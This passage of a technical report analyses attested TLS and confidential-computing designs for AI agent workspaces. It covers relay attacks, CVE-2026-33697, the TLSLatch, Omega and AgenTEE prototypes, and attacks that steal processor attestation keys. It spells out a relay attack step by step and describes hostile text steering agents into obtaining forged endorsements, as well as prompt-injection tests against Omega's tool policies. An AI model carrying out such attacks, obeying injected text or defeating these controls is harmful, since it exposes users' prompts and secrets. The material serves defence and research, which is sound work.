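The evidence for these failures comes from ProVerif, which treats encryption and signatures as ideal building blocks, lets an attacker read, drop and forge messages, and searches for a sequence that breaks a stated goal. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) describes a model in which the client is also the verifier and a physical machine runs several confidential VMs. The machine has an attestation key and a long-term key with an ordinary certificate. Each VM has its own key, called the ephemeral key, which appears in the quote.

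In the model, any of these keys may leak, but the client has the correct reference values and the manufacturer's public keys, and nothing in the VM changes between the check and its use. Real systems often have a separate verifier, so Sardar warned the TLS group that the model would reveal only some of the possible attacks.

The model covers the two existing protocols and five possible fixes to TLS-a.

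| Goal | RA-TLS | TLS-a | Fixes 1 to 4 | Fix 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is unaltered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The evidence is fresh | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The client has reached the right server | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both sides agree on all parameters | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The evidence matches the handshake's secret and keys | No | No | No | Yes |
| The evidence matches the key for application data | No | No | No | No |

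The goals allow for exceptions. For example, a protocol can still pass if it fails to authenticate the server only after certain keys have leaked. RA-TLS and TLS-a did not meet the goals even when no keys had leaked.

All five fixes restore the ordinary certificate. In one, the server signs the handshake twice, once with its long-term key and once with the enclave's key, because the existing TLS message can prove possession of only one key. The fifth also puts a value derived from the handshake's secret into the attestation quote.

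Even fix 5 does not meet the last goal, because the application key does not exist when the enclave makes the quote. This gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because TLS also derives the application key from the handshake's secret. An attacker who can't compute that secret can't compute the application key either.

### Relay attacks and CVE-2026-33697

A relay attack can still deceive a client that checks the server's identity. The attacker presents a genuine quote from the intended workspace as its own. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises a separate ProVerif analysis of this attack. The analysis starts from a version of TLS-a that already prevents diversion. The attacker has obtained the enclave's ephemeral private key and proceeds roughly as follows.

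1. The client starts a connection and sends a nonce. The attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the real workspace and passes on the nonce.
3. The workspace returns a genuine quote that covers the nonce and the ephemeral public key.
4. The attacker answers the client with a key share of its own, includes the quote, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
5. The client accepts. The attacker reads each prompt, forwards it to the workspace and returns the real reply, so the client notices nothing.

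The analysis tested seven sets of values that a quote might cover. Four were single values: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and an "early exporter" that TLS can compute before the server replies. The other three were combinations of these. All seven failed because none included the server's key share or a secret the two sides had derived from it, so nothing tied the quote to the key exchange that would protect the prompts.

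Sardar (2026) lists the products that used these mechanisms. Meta's confidential AI service covered only the client's TLS nonce, and still did so after the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it extensively without using formal methods. Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and a proof of concept from the industry group Confidential Computing Consortium combined an attestation nonce with the server's public key.

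CVE-2026-33697 is the public record of the flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential VMs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on SEV-SNP and TDX. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and rates the attack as complex and requiring local access. An attacker on the network would first need to get the key.

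Ionuț Mihalcea challenged that requirement at an IETF meeting in March 2026. According to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, he asked why the model considered a leak of the ephemeral key but not of the other key, and Sardar replied that this was the case in which the attack existed. The question is fair, because an attacker who can read one key from an enclave's memory can often read the prompts there too. But even if the memory protection is sound, an attacker could guess a key generated from weak random numbers. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues mention this cause, which is realistic because some AMD Zen 5 processors returned insufficiently random values while reporting success.

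The same draft lists 14 published advisories, three of which describe the same Cocos AI flaw. The most severe ones are not mainly about timing. In one, Contrast's policies failed to detect some substituted software images, and in another, Cocos AI could accept a SEV-SNP quote with empty report data. Moving attestation to after the handshake would not fix a verifier that skips these checks.

Several developers have abandoned intra-handshake attestation. Privasys archived its implementations in September 2026, and the consortium archived its proof of concept in July. According to the draft, Contrast and Meta's service remain vulnerable. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes a redesign at Cocos AI that uses binding it calls "Level 2", which corresponds to tying the evidence to the handshake's keys.

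### Whether attestation itself failed

News coverage presented the findings as a problem for the whole field. SC Magazine UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, for example, linked them to Europe's plans for sovereign clouds. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replied that the flaw was in a particular way of building the protocol, not in attestation or the hardware. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software.

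The reply is right about relay attacks and about diversion to a genuine workspace. In both cases the quote is true, but the client draws a false conclusion from it about the connection. Van Lare's claim that the research assumes a sound hardware root of trust is only partly true, because one form of diversion begins with a stolen attestation key. TEE.fail's forged TDX quotes show that such keys can be stolen in practice.

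Van Lare's remedy is to attest each enclave first and give only those that pass a shared secret, which the two ends then use to set up their connection. This stops a simple relay if the broker encrypts the secret to a public key in the quote, because an attacker who relays another machine's quote cannot decrypt the secret. But an attacker with a stolen attestation key could put its own public key in a forged quote and receive the secret. If several workspaces share that secret, the attacker could then impersonate all of them. The claim that only a genuine enclave could hold the secret therefore assumes that nobody can forge a quote.

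The remedy is also hard to apply to a person's laptop. The laptop would have to hold the secret too, but it usually has no enclave, so holding the secret would no longer prove that a machine had passed attestation.

Combining certificates with quotes can have the same problem. Sardar lists how to deliver the certificate's private key to the workspace as an open question. If a broker gives the key to any machine with a quote that passes verification, an attacker who forges one quote gets both credentials. The broker needs further evidence, such as an inventory of the owner's servers.

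*TEE Anchor* (2026) tries to supply such evidence by proving which organisation an attested machine belongs to. It argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that somebody can physically attack, and that a trusted organisation would keep its machines secure. This would help against an outsider who bought a server and extracted its key, but not against the organisation's own technicians.

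### Where the SEAT working group stands

The IETF has a working group, SEAT, to standardise attested TLS. Its charter, in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires the protocol to work alongside ordinary server authentication. The protocol may not add or change TLS messages or alter how TLS derives its keys. These limits rule out at least four of the five fixes in Sardar's table, including the one that did best. The charter also calls for formal analysis while the group is still writing the specification.

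Two of the proposals before the group differ on when attestation should happen. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) places it during the handshake, while *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) places it afterwards. The proposals share four authors, so they do not represent fully separate camps.

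At the March meeting, the chairs said the group would adopt a document on use cases before comparing solutions. Only 7 of the 26 people who answered a poll had read the latest proposal for attestation during the handshake. Its supporters argued that it now fitted the charter, but Sardar replied that it still altered TLS's key derivation. The proposal for attestation after the handshake reached version 05 on 2 November 2026 and was on the agenda for the next IETF meeting, but the group had still not adopted it.

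In that proposal, the client asks for evidence over the finished connection. The enclave calculates

Hash(public key ‖ exporter value)

and includes the result in its quote. The public key is the one in its certificate. The exporter value depends on the connection's secrets and on a nonce in the client's request. If an attacker sits between the client and the workspace with a separate connection to each, the two connections have different exporter values and the client rejects the quote.

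The quote must also contain a separate hash of the public key. The draft uses whichever hash function the TLS connection uses, but the report data on TDX and SEV-SNP holds only 64 bytes. Two SHA-256 hashes fit exactly, while two SHA-384 hashes need 96 bytes, so a workspace that follows NSA's rules would have to hash the two values together.

The draft lists requirements that the platform must enforce because the mathematics does not. The enclave must create the certificate's key and never export it, the measurements must cover the TLS software, and only approved code may request quotes. The client must wait for attestation before sending data, and neither side may resume an old session.

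Even with repeated attestation, two good quotes on one connection might come from different devices, which matters for a workspace in use for hours. At the March meeting, Jonathan Hoyland said that his analysis of exported authenticators, the TLS feature that carries the evidence, showed no link between successive ones. In April, Sardar (2026) reported in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that he knew of no attack on attestation after the handshake. The draft's formal proof was still unfinished at that time.

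### TLSLatch: attesting the key share

Standards take years, and many workspaces run web servers that their owners do not want to modify. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, a system built for such servers. It combines a confidential VM, attestation and ordinary server authentication, and it links the quote to the connection. It does not attest a GPU or identify an agent, and its design and security argument cover only classical key exchange.

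Gu, Chen and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could read a client's requests while the real service keeps answering them. Both require the attacker to pass the client's check of the server's identity, usually with a stolen certificate key.

- On the attested-environment route, the attacker also has access to a running enclave that the client's policy accepts. It receives the request through that enclave and forwards it to the real service.
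- On the copying route, the attacker uses an ordinary computer, but has copied the private key that the service's quote vouches for.

In some versions of RA-TLS with a certificate authority, the same key identifies the server and appears in the quote. Anyone who steals that key has everything the copying route requires. TLSLatch separates the server's identity from what is attested by attesting the server's key share, which is new for every connection.

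1. The client sends its ClientHello. A gate on the client's computer holds back everything that the client tries to send after it.
2. The server's TLS software replies with its key share Y. A program in the VM, called the observer, sees the outgoing message and records which local connection sent it.
3. The observer gets a quote that covers the hash H(server ‖ group ‖ Y).
4. The client calculates the same hash from the share that it received and compares it with the quote. Its TLS software checks the server's certificate in the usual way.
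5. If the attestation succeeds, the gate releases the waiting messages and leaves the connection alone from then on. If not, it drops them.

A stolen certificate key is no longer enough for the attack to work. If the attacker sends the client its own key share, the quote does not match that share. If it passes on the workspace's share, it cannot compute the session key because it does not know the matching private value.

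TLSLatch's security argument assumes that nobody can forge a quote or find a hash collision, that the observer endorses only shares created by the protected TLS software, that the client waits for the check, and that TLS itself is secure. An attacker with stolen attestation keys could forge quotes, but would still need the certificate key to break TLSLatch.

The assumption about the observer is harder to rely on in an agent workspace, because agents run new code all day. The observer sees network traffic but not the private keys. If hostile text causes an agent to run a program that sends a ServerHello with the attacker's key share, the observer might treat the message as genuine and endorse the share. Gu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that watching packets does not by itself prove where a private key is, and they rely on an approved kernel and TLS software. A workspace should therefore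 let the observer endorse only messages from the real TLS server's process, and keep the agent out of that process.

#### What the check costs

Gu, Chen and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese chip with its own form of confidential VM. The table gives the average time in milliseconds to open a connection and send data between two such VMs. Each request and reply had the size shown, and the network round trip took about a quarter of a millisecond.

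| Method | 1 KB | 1 MB | 64 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TLS | 2.19 | 6.44 | 193.56 |
| TLSLatch, server attests | 6.10 | 11.13 | 200.42 |
| TLSLatch, both ends attest | 8.88 | 13.94 | 207.93 |
| TLS+RA, both ends attest | 10.33 | 15.46 | 206.05 |
| Nested TNG, both ends attest | 30.80 | 37.36 | 322.28 |

*Separate but Together* (2025) proposes TLS+RA, which adds attestation to ordinary certificates so that either can fail without weakening the other. TLS+RA ties the attestation quote to the connection's shared secret, but needs changes to the TLS software. TNG is a gateway that wraps the original TLS connection in a second, attested one, so all traffic is encrypted twice.

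TLSLatch adds about 4 milliseconds when only the server attests. Most of that is the 3.4 milliseconds the processor takes to produce a quote, so the figure would differ on TDX or SEV-SNP. The extra time stayed between 3.7 and 4.0 milliseconds as the network round trip increased from 0.3 to 100 milliseconds, because attestation runs in parallel with the handshake.

On Linux, Windows and macOS clients, TLSLatch completed 1 KB requests in 57% to 66% less time than nested TNG. Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service was faster than TLSLatch at this size because it reuses a key from an earlier exchange. For 64 MB uploads, TLSLatch took 44% to 82% less time than Alibaba's service because Alibaba's software encrypts and encodes the data again.

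The main bottleneck is opening new connections. With 64 requests in progress at once, TLSLatch handled 271 a second and TLS+RA 291, compared with about 3,080 for ordinary TLS. The slowdown would matter for a busy public service, but much less for a workspace whose client opens a few connections and keeps them open for hours.

A batch mode reaches 94% of ordinary TLS's rate by covering many connections with one quote. However, it lets data through before confirming the connections, and confirmation comes on average more than four seconds after the oldest connection in each batch. An API key would already have been sent by then, so a workspace should not use this mode for secrets.

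### A worked binding for a hybrid handshake

The following binding illustrates how a workspace could combine these ideas with hybrid key exchange. It is not a standard or a product, and it has no formal proof. It roughly follows *SEAT Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues), which proposes binding values that are specific to one session and one direction and commit to the server's credential or the transcript.

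Report data = SHA-512(label ‖ nonce ‖ T ‖ D)

| Input | Content | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "agent-binding-v1-server" | 23 bytes |
| Nonce | A random number from the client | 32 bytes |
| T | SHA-512(ClientHello ‖ ServerHello) | 64 bytes |
| D | The hash of the workspace's manifest | 64 bytes |

The 183 bytes of input give a 64-byte result, which fills the report data field of a TDX or SEV-SNP quote. T covers the hybrid key shares from both sides. If both ends attest, the label prevents anyone from passing off a server's quote as a client's.

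1. The client offers only hybrid groups and completes an ordinary handshake, including the certificate check. It then sends the nonce but no other data.
2. The loader in the workspace, which the hardware measurements cover, confirms that its own TLS software created the reply. It calculates the report data and requests a quote.
3. The workspace sends the quote and D.
4. The client checks the quote's signature and the loader's measurements, compares D with an approved value, and recalculates the report data from the two messages that it sent and received.
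5. If everything matches, the client sends its files and credentials.

Although the ClientHello already contains fresh random data, the nonce lets the client ask for another quote an hour later without a new handshake. It also lets a separate verifier choose its own challenge.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues would object that everything in T is public. They say that a binding without a shared secret does not prevent relay attacks, and they criticise the latest proposal for attestation during the handshake on that ground. Their published analysis does not settle the matter here, because none of the seven mechanisms in it covers the server's key share. If the loader endorses only shares that its own TLS software created, an attacker who knows a share's secret cannot get a quote for that share. TLSLatch relies on the same reasoning.

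The binding fails if the loader will endorse a share from anywhere. Adding an exporter value would not fix this, because an attacker who has a connection with the client can calculate that connection's exporter value and submit it for signing. It is still sensible to add one where the TLS software makes it available, because it ties the quote to the connection's secrets and would guard against mistakes in how the loader matches messages to connections.

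A proof would also need to model the security of ML-KEM separately, even in a hybrid that keeps a Diffie-Hellman half. Sardar (2026), in *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, notes that existing ProVerif proofs of TLS depend on a symmetry of Diffie-Hellman that ML-KEM lacks.

| What the attacker substitutes | Does the binding stop it? |
|---|---|
| An old quote | Yes, because the nonce and T are new |
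| A genuine quote from another connection | Yes, because T differs |
| Its own key share, with a stolen certificate key | Yes, because the loader did not create the share |
| A different agent behind the same loader | Yes, if the client checks D |
| Another customer's identical workspace | No, but the certificate check does |
| A machine with no enclave and a stolen attestation key | No, but the attacker also needs the certificate key |
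| An unprotected GPU behind a genuine VM | Only if the measured loader checks the GPU |

The loader must also be the only software that can request quotes. If the agent could request them too, hostile text might cause it to request one for the attacker's handshake. That quote would contain the correct measurements and any report data the attacker chose.

An attacker who only records the traffic gains nothing from the attestation quote, because its report data is just a hash. An active attacker with a quantum computer could still impersonate the workspace if the server's certificate and the attestation both use classical keys, because the attacker could run the handshake on their own machine and forge both signatures.

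## Omega and AgenTEE: two prototypes that run agents in enclaves

A secure connection brings a client's data to an enclave, but the workspace may then pass it between several agents, a model and tools from different companies. Two research prototypes separate these components in opposite ways. Omega, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, puts many agents into one AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM and runs a model on an NVIDIA H100. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses Arm CCA to run the agent, the model and each third-party application in separate confidential VMs.

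Both designs include enclaves and remote attestation. Only Omega covers a GPU, and neither uses post-quantum cryptography.

### Many agents in one VM

Omega's developers, at the Technical University of Munich and INESC-ID in Lisbon, first looked at giving every agent its own confidential VM. Each VM took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on one server. That makes separate VMs a poor fit for agents that start helpers on demand, so Omega runs many agents in one VM.

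AMD's processors can divide a confidential VM into privilege levels and record, for each page of memory, which levels may use it. Omega's design has three:

- Level 0, the most powerful, runs the monitor, a small program that sets the other levels' permissions and keeps boot measurements in a virtual TPM.
- Level 1 runs the platform, which handles storage, the network and the GPU. It also runs the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks what they ask for.
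- Level 2 runs the agents and the model service. They have no direct access to the network or disk and must ask the platform for both.

These levels protect the orchestrator from the agents but don't protect the agents from each other, because all agents run at level 2. The platform separates the agents by giving each one its own page tables, much as an ordinary operating system separates programs. The platform uses Linux and a Python orchestrator, so this separation depends on a lot of conventional software.

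The platform also keeps the agents' long-term memory in an encrypted log on the host's disk. Each entry includes a number from a trusted counter, so the operator cannot pass off an old copy of the log as the current one.

When the developers tested Omega, the prototype did not yet have the privilege levels or the measured boot. They separately estimated that the levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time, based on a round trip of about 0.01 milliseconds between two levels. Adding the levels would therefore hardly change the speed figures, but this central isolation mechanism remains untested in Omega itself.

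### From platform start to a finished task

The platform starts once, when the VM boots.

1. Before the VM starts, the processor measures the monitor.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the platform. The virtual TPM records a hash of each, and boot continues only if the hashes match reference values inside the monitor.
3. The platform attests the GPU and sets up an encrypted session with it.

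Because the monitor contains the reference values, a client that recognises the monitor's measurement can also rely on the platform. But every platform update requires a new monitor, and clients then need its measurement.

Platform attestation takes place before the client's first task.

4. The client sends a nonce.
5. The platform creates a Diffie-Hellman key pair and requests a quote. The report data covers the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the public key.
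6. The client checks the quote, the GPU's report and the boot measurements. It then completes the key exchange and encrypts all its later requests with the shared key.

After that, the client can run an agent.

7. The client sends a task, a policy and a new nonce.
8. If this is the agent's first task, Omega downloads its code, model, adapters and standing policy from a registry. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. Omega hashes each item and stores the hashes in protected memory.
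9. The agent carries out the task while the orchestrator checks its calls to tools and other agents.
10. Omega hashes the input, the client's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and the nonce in a report, which it returns with the result and the relevant part of the activity log.

The developers call this differential attestation because Omega measures only what is new and reuses the rest. The two reports together cover everything in the table.

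| Component | When the system measures it |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Before the VM starts |
| Firmware, platform and orchestrator | During boot |
| GPU | At platform start |
| Agent code, model, adapters and the agent's standing policy | At first use |
| The client's policy, the input and the result | For every task |

With SHA-384 hashes, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Attesting the input and result added about 0.2 seconds. If these steps run one after another, attestation takes about 26 seconds for a first task and about 0.2 seconds for later ones.

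Omega reuses a model's stored hash, which describes the file it loaded, perhaps weeks earlier. If an attacker has since changed the copy in memory, the new report will still contain the old hash. The GPU's report also dates from when the platform started, so it cannot contain the client's nonce. The client has to trust the platform to have kept the same GPU session since then, which is reasonable if the platform is sound.

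The developers checked the protocol with Tamarin, which searches for attacks as ProVerif does. They proved that if a client accepts the platform's evidence, it shares a secret key with a genuine Omega instance, and that an accepted result came from the components in the report. They modelled the two phases separately and assumed that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works correctly.

The proof holds for any genuine instance with the right configuration, including one that belongs to another party. A client therefore still needs to check an ordinary certificate to avoid being diverted to someone else's instance.

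### Limiting what an agent may do

Attestation identifies the agent, and Omega's policies restrict its actions. The policies apply to calls made through two common protocols, MCP for tools and A2A for other agents.

A policy is a set of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". The conditions can restrict the server, the function, its arguments and the number of calls, or require the user's permission. A policy for a shopping agent might require all of the following:

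- `isInList(s, allowed_servers)`: the server is on an approved list.
- `functionIs("buy_item")`: the agent is calling the purchase function.
- `le(numCalls("buy_item"), 1)`: the number of purchases is at most one.

This should prevent a web page from misleading the agent into buying a second guitar. But mistakes in a policy are easy to make and hard to notice. The paper's version of this example appears to misspell the function's name inside `numCalls`. If so, the count would stay at zero, and the agent could buy any number of guitars.

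The orchestrator evaluates policies outside the agent's memory, so the agent cannot edit or skip them. If a policy forbids a call, the agent receives an error message and can try something else. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a reply from the model.

To test the policies, the developers tried five kinds of attack, such as sending private files to a stranger, on an agent with simulated tools. Between 90% and 100% of the attempts succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one. For one kind of attack, the result with a policy assumes that the user refuses when Omega asks for confirmation.

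However, the developers wrote a policy to match each attack. The results show that Omega enforces its rules, but a workspace's owner would have to anticipate an attack to write the right rule. Even with a policy, hostile text could still disrupt the work. The strongest model made the correct tool call 99% of the time in normal use, 71% under attack without a policy and 81% under attack with one.

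### What sharing a VM saves

The developers compared Omega with three other setups that gave every agent its own container or VM. The containers and ordinary VMs used a GPU without confidential mode.

| Omega's result | Against containers | Against ordinary VMs | Against confidential VMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start an agent | 3.3 times longer | 65 times shorter | 181 times shorter |
| Memory for idle agents | 1.54 GiB more in total | 5.7 times less | 10.6 times less |
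| Time per step of a task | 36% longer | 7% longer | 5% to 20% shorter |
| Time to the model's first output | 31.3 ms against 20.4 | 31.3 ms against 22.7 | 31.3 ms against 31.8 |

Going by the start-up ratios, Omega can start an agent in about a tenth of a second. This would help most on a busy service with many short tasks. In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds when each agent had its own confidential VM. Omega cut this delay about twentyfold. Saving 18 seconds at the start makes little difference to a single agent that runs for hours.

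The paper's introduction overstates Omega's measured performance. It says Omega matches non-confidential deployments, but Omega's steps took 36% longer than those of agents in containers. It also says messages between agents were more than ten times faster than between separate confidential VMs, but the largest improvement in the detailed results is 7.4 times. The developers also excluded the time spent hashing components from the task times.

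### A separate VM for each owner

AgenTEE is for phones and similar devices, and it mainly protects the companies whose software runs on them. The agent's developer, the model's developer and the application companies don't trust each other or the phone's operating system. They all trust Arm's hardware and its firmware, including the Realm Management Monitor (about 27,000 lines of code), but they don't have to trust the phone's hypervisor (about 300,000 lines).

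Each company starts its own VM and checks it before sending any secrets:

1. The phone loads a public image into the VM, and Arm's firmware measures it.
2. The VM opens a TLS connection to its owner and sends an attestation token, Arm's equivalent of a quote.
3. The owner compares the measurements with the values it expects.
4. If they match, the owner sends its private files over the same connection. These may be model weights, prompts or the agent's code.

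The public image contains no secrets, so its measurement identifies the software that receives the private files but not the files themselves. The owner knows what it sent, but another company that attests the same VM learns only which public image it started from. The VM could fix this by adding a hash of each private file to one of Arm's extensible measurements before using the file.

Abdollahi and colleagues do not specify what links the token to the TLS connection. Without a link, an attacker could relay someone else's genuine token and receive the weights. The VM could prevent this by hashing the owner's nonce together with the public key that authenticates its TLS connection, then putting the hash in the token's challenge field.

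AgenTEE also assumes that users trust their own devices. An ordinary app passes the user's request to the agent's VM, so the phone's operating system can read the request. On a rented server, the cloud operator could read it too, so a remote client would need a connection that ends inside the agent's VM.

### How two VMs share protected memory

Normally, each page of memory either belongs to a single confidential VM or is open to the hypervisor. Two VMs on the same machine therefore have to encrypt everything they exchange. AgenTEE avoids this with a mechanism that Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues added to Arm's firmware in *CAEC* (2025).

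On Arm, the hardware keeps the host out of every confidential VM, but the firmware keeps the VMs apart. A firmware change can therefore let two VMs share a page without giving the host access. The CAEC paper suggests that AMD SEV-SNP would need new hardware to allow this sharing.

Suppose the agent's VM wants to share memory with the model's VM.

1. When each VM starts, the firmware gives it a unique identifier and includes this in its attestation token.
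2. Each owner attests the other owner's VM. If satisfied, it gives the other VM's identifier to its own VM.
3. The agent's VM marks a region of its memory for sharing. It names the model's VM and chooses whether that VM may write to the region or only read it.
4. The model's VM reserves an address range of the same size and asks to join.
5. The firmware checks that each VM has named the other, then makes the same physical memory available to both.

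The identifier prevents a malicious host from replacing the model's VM after the owners have finished their checks. The host could shut down that VM and start a different one at the same address, but CAEC gives each new VM a new identifier, so the replacement could not join the shared memory. The agent's VM can end the sharing at any time, and the firmware then removes the other VM's access.

CAEC adds 1,825 lines of code, or about 6%, to the firmware. In the best case, exchanging data this way took 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting it and passing it through memory that the host could read. Two VMs can also share one copy of a model, which reduced total memory use by 17% to 44%.

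### How the 5.15% figure was measured

No CCA hardware was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues tested AgenTEE, so they used a Radxa Rock 5B, a small computer with an older-generation Arm processor. *OpenCCA* (2025) describes the software that lets such a board run CCA's firmware and operating systems. The board lacks the hardware that keeps the host out of protected memory, so the tests could measure speed but not security. Speeds on real CCA processors may also differ.

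The tests used a chatbot and a trip planner, each with two small language models. Abdollahi and colleagues ran the agent and model as two ordinary programs, then in two ordinary VMs, and then in two confidential VMs with CAEC's shared memory. The table gives the median time for nine typical requests.

| Agent and model | Ordinary programs | Ordinary VMs | AgenTEE | AgenTEE's overhead over programs |
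|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 s | 96.29 s | 98.25 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 s | 284.90 s | 289.55 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 s | 168.99 s | 170.77 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 s | 473.26 s | 485.18 s | 4.9% |

The paper lists 4.08% for the last row, but the times it reports work out to 4.9%. Both figures are below the headline limit of 5.15%, which applies to the whole request. For the model's computation alone, the overhead reached 6.57% in the chatbot test with GPT-2.

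AgenTEE took only 1% to 2.5% longer than ordinary VMs, so a good part of the overhead comes from using VMs at all. The percentages are low partly because the model was slow. The trip planner took eight minutes to answer, so a delay of a few seconds adds little to the total. On a fast GPU, the same delay would be a much larger share. The tests did not include a third-party application's VM, and the figures leave out the time needed to start and attest the VMs.

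### What one compromised component can reach

The table follows from the two designs as their developers describe them. It assumes that Omega's missing privilege levels are in place.

| Compromised component | Omega | AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its own memory, plus the tools and agents its policy allows | Its own VM, the memory it shares and the network |
| The model service | Prompts from every agent that uses the model, but no direct network access | Prompts from the agent, and the network |
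| A third-party application | It normally runs outside and sees what agents send it | Its own VM, the memory it shares and the network |
| The platform or orchestrator | All agents, models and policies in the VM | No equivalent |
| The monitor (Omega) or Arm's firmware (AgenTEE) | The whole VM | Every confidential VM on the device |

The platform is the weak point of Omega's design. A malicious agent that exploits a flaw in the platform can read its neighbours' memory and change their policies. It can also deceive clients, because the platform's software takes the later measurements and requests the quotes. The client would still see the correct monitor and the hashes of honest agents. Sharing a VM is therefore riskier when the agents belong to different customers than when one owner runs them all.

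AgenTEE contains that kind of failure better, because a flaw in one VM's operating system does not expose another VM's private memory. But each VM can use the network and AgenTEE has no policy engine, so a malicious model could copy the agent's prompts from shared memory and send them to the model's developer. Attestation would prevent this only if somebody had examined everything in the model's VM, including the files that arrived after the measurement.

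### Keeping separate VMs off the network

Several of AgenTEE's developers later worked on MICA, which addresses this problem (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Sharing is caring*). MICA builds on CAEC but does not require the VMs to trust each other. It restricts where a VM can send data rather than relying on the VM's code to keep a secret.

Each VM starts normally and then gives the firmware a policy that the VM cannot change afterwards. The policy lists the VM's shared memory regions and the ways it may contact the host. It can also set conditions for partner VMs, such as requiring that the model's VM have no contact with the host. The firmware disconnects everything the policy does not list and checks whether the partners' policies are compatible. If they conflict, it shuts down the VM that just submitted its policy.

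In one example, an agent can reach the external network only through a small gateway VM, which checks every destination. New code that the agent writes and runs cannot open another route, so there is no need to predict the hash of every script it might write. A client can also request one attestation report that covers the whole group of VMs, their policies and their connections.

MICA makes the firmware 7% larger. On the same kind of board that AgenTEE used, uploading a policy took about 1.5 seconds. Attesting a group of two VMs took 0.25 seconds, and attesting a group of three took 0.6 seconds. The complete agent examples ran only in an emulator, and Al Sadi and colleagues say CCA chips are still not widely available.

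The restrictions do not cover hidden signals in the timing of a VM's activity. A malicious agent could also hide data in a request to an approved website, so the gateway's rules matter as much as the firmware's. A gateway with an Omega-style policy could check the function and its arguments as well as the destination.

With MICA, separate VMs are the better arrangement when the components come from companies that do not trust each other. A single owner who runs many short-lived agents may still prefer Omega's design because it needs far less memory and runs on processors already on sale.

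### When an agent calls something outside

In Omega, the orchestrator checks a call to an outside tool against the policy, then passes it to the platform to send. TLS can hide the contents from the cloud operator, but the tool's provider still receives them. Omega's design requires outside tools to be measured and authenticated first. This stops an impostor but does not control what a genuine provider does with the data.

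AgenTEE can keep an application's API keys in that application's own VM, so the agent can use the service without seeing the keys. If the application contacts its company's servers, the data it sends also leaves the protected area.

Both systems run the language model locally. To use a commercial model available only as an online service, an owner would have to send prompts out of the workspace. The provider could then read them, unless it also ran the model in an enclave that the workspace could attest.

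Forough and two colleagues, who all worked on AgenTEE, describe Omega as one of the more complete steps towards a confidential system for agents, but find that it does not fully solve how to trace results through long chains of delegation. If an agent in Omega asks an outside agent for help and that agent asks another, Omega can record the answer it receives but not everything that produced it.

They also warn that an operator can learn from the pattern of activity even if it cannot read the contents. It may see when an agent calls a tool or how much data the agent sends. CAEC reveals some of this information to the operator directly, because the firmware has to give the host the location and size of each shared region.

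### The cryptography in both systems

Omega uses Diffie-Hellman between the client and the platform, and between the platform and the GPU. Someone who recorded the client's exchange could break it later with a quantum computer. The client performs this exchange only once and uses the resulting key for all later requests, so breaking it could expose them all.

Making the client's exchange hybrid would be fairly simple. The platform could create X25519 and ML-KEM-768 key pairs and include a hash of both public keys in the report data. The client would check the quote, run Encaps with the ML-KEM public key and complete the X25519 exchange. Unlike in the yellowpages service, it is safe for the report data to cover only the public keys, because the enclave would create the ML-KEM key pair and nobody else could decrypt what the client sent.

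AgenTEE uses TLS to deliver the owners' private files, but Abdollahi and colleagues do not specify a post-quantum key exchange. The owners could protect the model weights from later decryption by allowing only hybrid groups. The shared memory needs no such change, because the VMs pass data through it without a key exchange or network traffic.

Neither paper describes post-quantum signatures for its attestation evidence, so an active adversary with a quantum computer could still forge that evidence. Omega's connection to the GPU would also keep using classical cryptography until NVIDIA changed it.

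## Forged quotes without a quantum computer: stolen attestation keys on Intel and AMD

Every design described so far depends on the processor maker's signature. In 2025 and 2026, researchers obtained valid signatures on false quotes without a quantum computer, twice with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory and twice with software alone.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Processors | Maker's response |
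|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | A key that signs SGX quotes | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | On Intel, a key that certifies attestation keys. On AMD, keys from inside a VM | Intel 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Out of scope, no fix |
| Fabricked (2026) | Hypervisor and boot firmware | None | Access to a VM's memory, and false attestation reports | AMD Zen 5 | Firmware fix |
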